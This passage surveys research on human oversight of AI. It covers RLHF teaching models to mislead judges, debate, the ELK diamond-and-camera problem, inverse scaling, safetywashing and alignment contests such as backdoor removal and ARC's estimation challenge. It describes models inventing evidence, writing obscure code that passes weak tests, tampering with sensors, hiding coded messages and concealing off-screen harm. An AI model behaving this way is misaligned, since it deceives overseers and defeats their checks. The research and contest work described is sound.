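Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens with text and code in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method used to train the robot hand and most chatbots. The researchers chose two tasks for which they had the right answers and the judges did not.

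In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired more people, but dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

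Wen and colleagues trained small, 7-billion-parameter models on proxies for human approval. For the question-answering task, they used two versions of a reward model, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because judges in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests. For 250 questions per task, judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

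| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

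Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance, and even before training the judges did only a little better than chance on the questions. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so with three minutes the judges had to rely on the model's argument.

Training improved the models' arguments but not their answers. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but judges found the evidence invented after training more convincing, and the trained models were less likely to contradict themselves halfway through. The trained models' programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so judges ran tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all four tests its judge wrote, and the judge was 100% confident that it worked, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the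 dataset.

The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, correctness improved and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

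### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious faults in the question-answering experiments. The training software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer from its passage, and the reward model had no passage to check answers against. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

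They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that had room for the whole passage, and showed the passage to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not rerun the human evaluation.

The programming experiment had a milder version of this flaw, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on programs.

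A version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, appears on the forum LessWrong with a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies without the computing budgets of the leading laboratories also have to shorten their inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long reference.

The critique is convincing on the main point in dispute, whether ordinary training produces this effect, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. But the finding about human judges still holds. People who had the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue well. The two results are also consistent, since the language model learned to give correct answers when the reward model could see the passage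 and merely correct-sounding ones when it couldn't.

Later studies found related effects in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and in a set of marketplace conversations it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims. In *RLHS* (2025), people rated marketplace chatbots before and after receiving hindsight information. A chatbot trained on immediate approval averaged 3.74 before and 2.65 after, and the immediate ratings had no significant relation to how useful it was. One trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account averaged 3.71 in hindsight. Delaying the rating is therefore a promising remedy when the consequences appear soon enough.

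Invented references are a simple example of the same gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced, and that systems for collecting preferences leave out this laborious step.

### Errors that judges share

Judges also make mistakes when nobody has trained a system to exploit them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preferences reflect many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. When the researchers varied how assertive the answers were, people preferred the more assertive ones, and the change also affected which errors they marked. Asking judges to list errors, as the WMT translation contest does, may therefore not remove the bias.

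In Wen and colleagues' programming task, judges' verdicts on the same program agreed moderately with one another (a correlation of 0.63) and less with the right answer (0.49).

Adding judges doesn't remove errors that they share. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right with probability

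10 × 0.751³ × 0.249² + 5 × 0.751⁴ × 0.249 + 0.751⁵ ≈ 0.90

The raters fell well short of 90% because they tended to go wrong on the same sentences. BASALT's leaderboards have the same limit.

### Experts, time and AI assistance

Hiring better judges can help, but they still miss errors. Professional translators saw errors that WMT's crowd workers had missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), however, AI critics caught many more of the bugs planted in code than contractors with Python experience did. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes over each piece of code, but some lacked the knowledge that a task needed, which partly explains the gap.

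More time should help when judges could find the answer by reading. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, cite 89% accuracy for people with access to the full text, on hard questions from the dataset that Wen and colleagues used. Wen's judges had three minutes and were right less than 60% of the time. The questions and formats differed, so the gap shows only roughly how much more time helps.

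Another reply is to let judges question the AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. A chatbot's first answer was right on three of the four, and people knew it was usually but not always right. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its first answer. The half who had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but not reliably better overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

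Jain and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, well ahead of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

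The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. Showing only its search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and did not reduce it when the fact-checker was wrong. With this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

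By a third round of experiments, the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. Organisers who give judges an assistant would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

### Debate in front of a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

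Khan and colleagues tested human judges with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Software marked each quotation as verified if it appeared in the story. The judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

Khan and colleagues also selected AI advisers and debaters for persuasiveness, using AI judges to measure the effect. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, as Wen's result would suggest, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Optimising for approval did less damage when an opponent had a reason to point out errors. They doubt that debate would work without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

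In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without verified quotations, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Combining several judges' answers by vote gave 62.5%, up from 43.1%.

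Despite these gains, the judges still got more than a third of the two-choice questions wrong. Much of the difference from the 88% accuracy of Khan's judges may be because Carro's judges had nothing to verify, although Khan's judges also had weeks of practice, while Carro's judged only one debate each.

AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers gave it no prior belief, but most other models showed no significant improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which every method of oversight worked less often against stronger systems.

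Debate can also be used to train models, which puts more pressure on the judge. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. But they also cite evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, the result reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

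### Which BASALT tasks are exposed

BASALT's judges watch the view from a camera that the agent controls. The Minecraft agent can therefore point the camera elsewhere, whereas the robot hand could only block the view. How much this matters depends on the task.

| Task | What the video shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | The whole search, the cave and the decision to stop | Almost nothing |
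| MakeWaterfall | The agent pouring the water, and the final picture | Little, because the picture is the goal |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | The fence and animals, while the camera faces them | A gap in the fence, animals that escape, damage to the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | The walls and roof, during the final tour | The inside of the house, damage to the village |

In FindCave, a three-minute video shows a judge nearly everything that matters. The judge might mistake a dark hollow for a cave, but the agent has little to gain by pointing the camera elsewhere. The waterfall task is also fairly safe, because an agent that takes a picture people find beautiful has done most of what its designers wanted.

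Judges are more easily misled in the two village tasks because both forbid harm to the village, and harm can happen off-screen. An agent that tramples a farm while facing the other way gets the same rating as a careful one. The tour at the end of the house task partly fixes this, much like the white lines in the robot-hand scene, but it covers only the house.

The contests are weak evidence that agents won't learn such tricks. Few teams trained agents on human comparisons, and KAIROS's 2022 agent, which was trained this way, was probably too weak to do the tasks, let alone hide damage while doing them.

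Minecraft would be a good place to test whether agents learn to mislead human judges, because a program with access to the simulator can record every broken block and injured villager. Researchers could train a capable agent on human comparisons for a village task, then ask judges which of two agents did less harm, using videos from before and after training. If the judges' answers matched the simulator's record less often after training, the agent would have learned to mislead them. At the pace of BEDD's judges, 500 comparisons, half from before training and half from after, would take 45 hours, compared with the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues spent.

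## Prizes for alignment research: the ELK prize and the Inverse Scaling Prize

Entrants in some contests submit ideas or test questions instead of agents. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation, paid for proposals on a general version of the robot-hand problem, in which something looks right on camera but isn't. Later that year the Inverse Scaling Prize paid for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger.

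An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, had struggled to keep people interested. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to the Alignment Forum's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The organisers named a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time as bottlenecks.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It works like this:

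1. A model called the predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People say which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their verdicts.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best verdict.

The search may select actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. People would approve the predicted video because it shows a diamond. But the predictor got the video right, so its internal calculations must reflect the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the predictor to report that information when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

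The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Two different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into terms people understand. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training examples leave out such cases. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

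The reward in Wen's experiments had a similar flaw, since it couldn't distinguish a correct answer from one that was only convincing. ARC's version of the problem is harder because it requires a method that works however capable the model becomes.

### How ARC judged the proposals

ARC does this research on paper, as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The world has to make sense but doesn't have to be likely. Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept this strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

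ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample published so far and so required ARC to think of a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that was either promising enough or needed a new idea to defeat. When ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

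This gave entrants a way to check their own work before submitting it, which BASALT's entrants lacked. ARC still awarded prizes at its own discretion and conceded that the rules weren't fully precise.

The contest received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000.

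According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it moving. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", even though reality has barely changed since the previous attempt. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

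ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to its internal state that greatly changes the situation it describes. The honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

Another popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Entrants hoped that honest answers would carry more useful information than guesses about what people believe. But a reporter can cheat by hiding a code in the phrasing of its answers, and proposals vulnerable to this received only an honourable mention. Other entrants prevented this by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. The breaker then needed a reporter that hid its code in claims no observation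 could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to those proposals.

Winning an ELK prize meant that a proposal had made ARC work harder to break it, but ARC still described a counterexample to every family of winning entries. The judges also admit to making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Because ARC both set the problem and judged the answers, a clever approach that didn't fit its framing could easily have won nothing.

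### What the ELK prize led to

In its 2021 report, ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 there would be significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The contest produced no solution. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

ARC continued this work in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which keeps the example of the diamond and the cameras and describes a new approach to telling real safety from tampering. Others ran experiments on the problem, including the open research group EleutherAI, whose project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with identifying it. The original report probably did more than the prize to attract this interest, though the prize gave people a reason to read the report closely.

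ARC said from the start that a major purpose of the ELK prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. In 2026 it described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". There is some evidence that the prize served its teaching purpose, as Jacob Hilton, who won prizes in the first round, now works at ARC and helps to run its latest contest. One case can't show that the prize made the difference, since winners may already have been heading into the field.

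### Tasks that larger models do worse on

The Inverse Scaling Prize ran from June to October 2022. Language models usually improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The organisers asked entrants for important tasks on which models instead get worse, hoping to find cases where ordinary training teaches behaviour that could become dangerous.

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to show accuracy falling as models got larger. Anyone with models of several sizes could measure this, but people had to judge whether a task was important. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first winners, reports 43 entries and four third prizes in the first round. By the end, the organisers had received more than 80 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned. They awarded neither the grand prize nor any of the five second prizes, because no entry revealed a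 robust, major problem that would matter in the long term.

McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, trace the 11 winning tasks and similar cases to four likely causes:

- **Memory beats instructions.** One task tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. Larger models are more likely to answer 3.
- **Imitation.** The model copies undesirable patterns from its training text.
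- **An easier question gets in the way.** The model answers a simple task hidden inside the harder one.
- **Misleading examples.** In the "hindsight neglect" task, the prompt shows several bets in which the wise ones won and the foolish ones lost. It then asks about a wise bet that lost, and larger models more often call it a bad decision.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) soon tested the tasks on larger models. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, the accuracy curve for every task became U-shaped or flat. When models could write out intermediate steps, accuracy on many tasks rose with model size throughout.

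The contest's organisers objected to the paper's first version because it had changed some tasks. It gave some a worked example, which is a large hint, and removed from another some of the misleading examples that caused the failure. The figure of six comes from the revised version. In 2023 GPT-4 also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect.

The reversals aren't very surprising. The first four winning tasks mostly exposed reasoning mistakes, which a model that reasons better should eventually stop making. The organisers wanted failures that persist or get worse because training encourages them, and a downward trend across 2022 models was only a proxy for that. The judges withheld the larger prizes because of this difference, which the formula alone did not measure.

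The Inverse Scaling Prize produced datasets that other researchers could use. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites them as evidence that greater model capacity can reinforce undesirable behavior, and builds new tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Later work that built on this prize is easier to find than work that built on the ELK prize, probably because a dataset is easier to reuse than a proposal already shown to fail.

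### Safetywashing

The Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tests on which models do worse as they become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that on many AI safety benchmarks, more capable models do better. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

They measured this across dozens of models, roughly as follows:

1. Collect each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combine them into one capability score. The combination is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.
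2. Rank the models by capability score, and rank them again by their results on a safety benchmark.
3. Calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

For n models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two have swapped places. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A researcher who knew only the models' capability could predict almost the whole safety ranking.

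Many benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge and ratings of chat quality such as Chatbot Arena's, correlated highly with capability and with the computing power used in training, but most tests of social bias did not.

A contest scored on benchmarks like these rewards whoever has the strongest model, even if the winner's alignment method contributed nothing. Contests judged by humans have the same problem. If OpenAI had released a better version of VPT before the 2022 BASALT contest, every team that used it might have received higher ratings from the judges without learning any better from human feedback.

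Ren and colleagues want the field to define safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. This helps in deciding which problems need extra effort, since companies will improve capability anyway. It is less convincing as a definition of safety, because an agent that wrecks a village after misunderstanding its instructions has caused real harm, and a more capable agent might well avoid it.

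Correlation also can't show why two scores rise together. Developers may give their largest models the most safety training, in which case a high correlation could partly reflect that training.

The correlation can also change. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling tasks would easily have passed any test for safetywashing, because scores on them fell as models grew. But on six of the 11 tasks, scores stopped falling once models were large enough. Anyone who uses such a test to choose a contest's benchmark would need to repeat it with each generation of models.

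A more direct check is to start from one model and see whether a method improves safety while preserving capability. Anthropic did this in 2026 with AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. For deception, the agents' methods raised safety scores and preserved capability. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit with multi-turn conversations, which tested whether the method worked only on the benchmark.

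### Contests in 2026

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) builds a similar check into its score. Entrants try to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave, from models that the organisers supply. The score is the geometric mean of the model's remaining usefulness U and the success of the removal M:

score = √(U × M)

A team that leaves the model untouched might have U = 100 and M = 0, for a score of zero. A team that keeps 99% of the usefulness and removes half the backdoor behaviour scores about 70. Teams therefore can't win by bringing a better model or by making the existing one useless.

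The winning team, AIST_ICT, averaged 90.98 over six tasks, ahead of UNIST with 87.07 and ptrcklv with 86.76. Most of its lead over UNIST came from the two classification tasks, where it was about eight points ahead, and the last task, where it scored 76.21 against 68.33. UNIST was slightly ahead on the other three. The formula makes it easy to compare teams, but it can only reward the removal of backdoors that the organisers know about.

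Another contest, Aletheia's Quest, was about detecting when AI models lie. Competing in it led EleutherAI to explore hundreds of lie detectors on more than 30 datasets, some of them new.

ARC returned to contests in 2026 with a task that a program can score. It wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because a very capable system might recognise the tests. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* therefore asks for methods that can use a network's internal weights, starting with small networks whose weights are random. Given the weights, an entrant's program must estimate the network's average output over random inputs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scores each network by

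error × max(0.5, C / B)

where the error is the mean squared error of the estimates, C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower is better. The simple alternative is to run the network on random inputs and average the results, and halving the number of inputs roughly doubles the squared error of that method. The formula halves the penalty in return, so plain sampling gets about the same score at half the budget as at the full budget. To beat it, a team needs a better method.

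ARC expects the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, but the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods that analyse the weights more competitive. This is reasonable for a contest meant to develop such methods, but it makes a second-phase win for them weaker evidence that they are better in general.

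Entrants could also cheat the formula by doing calculations that the counting software missed, so the organisers banned all computation outside that software in the second phase. Automated checks screen every entry, and a person reviews any case the checks can't resolve. The diamond contest had needed a similar inspection of entrants' code.

ARC added a judged prize for ideas, much as BASALT had added research prizes. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* sets aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves ARC's understanding. The judges expect to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that made the largest improvement. Unlike BASALT's advisers, they therefore tie the prize to evidence that the ideas work. In the second phase, the first prize for score alone is $50,000.

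The larger score prizes lead to secrecy. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by a writer on the contest's forum, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that beat the entrant's own, nearly all without any published explanation. The census concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". A field that wants to learn from its contests gains much less from a high score that nobody can explain than from a slightly lower one with a good write-up.

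ARC obtained its latest result without a contest. Its researchers had conjectured that, for any computation with random inputs, some method of analysing the computation's structure beats sampling by a certain margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases where this holds and a counterexample that disproves the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The counterexample does not refute the weaker principle behind ARC's programme, that such methods can at least match sampling. For the 2022 ELK prize, ARC's staff had to look for flaws in 197 proposals themselves. An AI that finds counterexamples could make such a contest much less work to judge.
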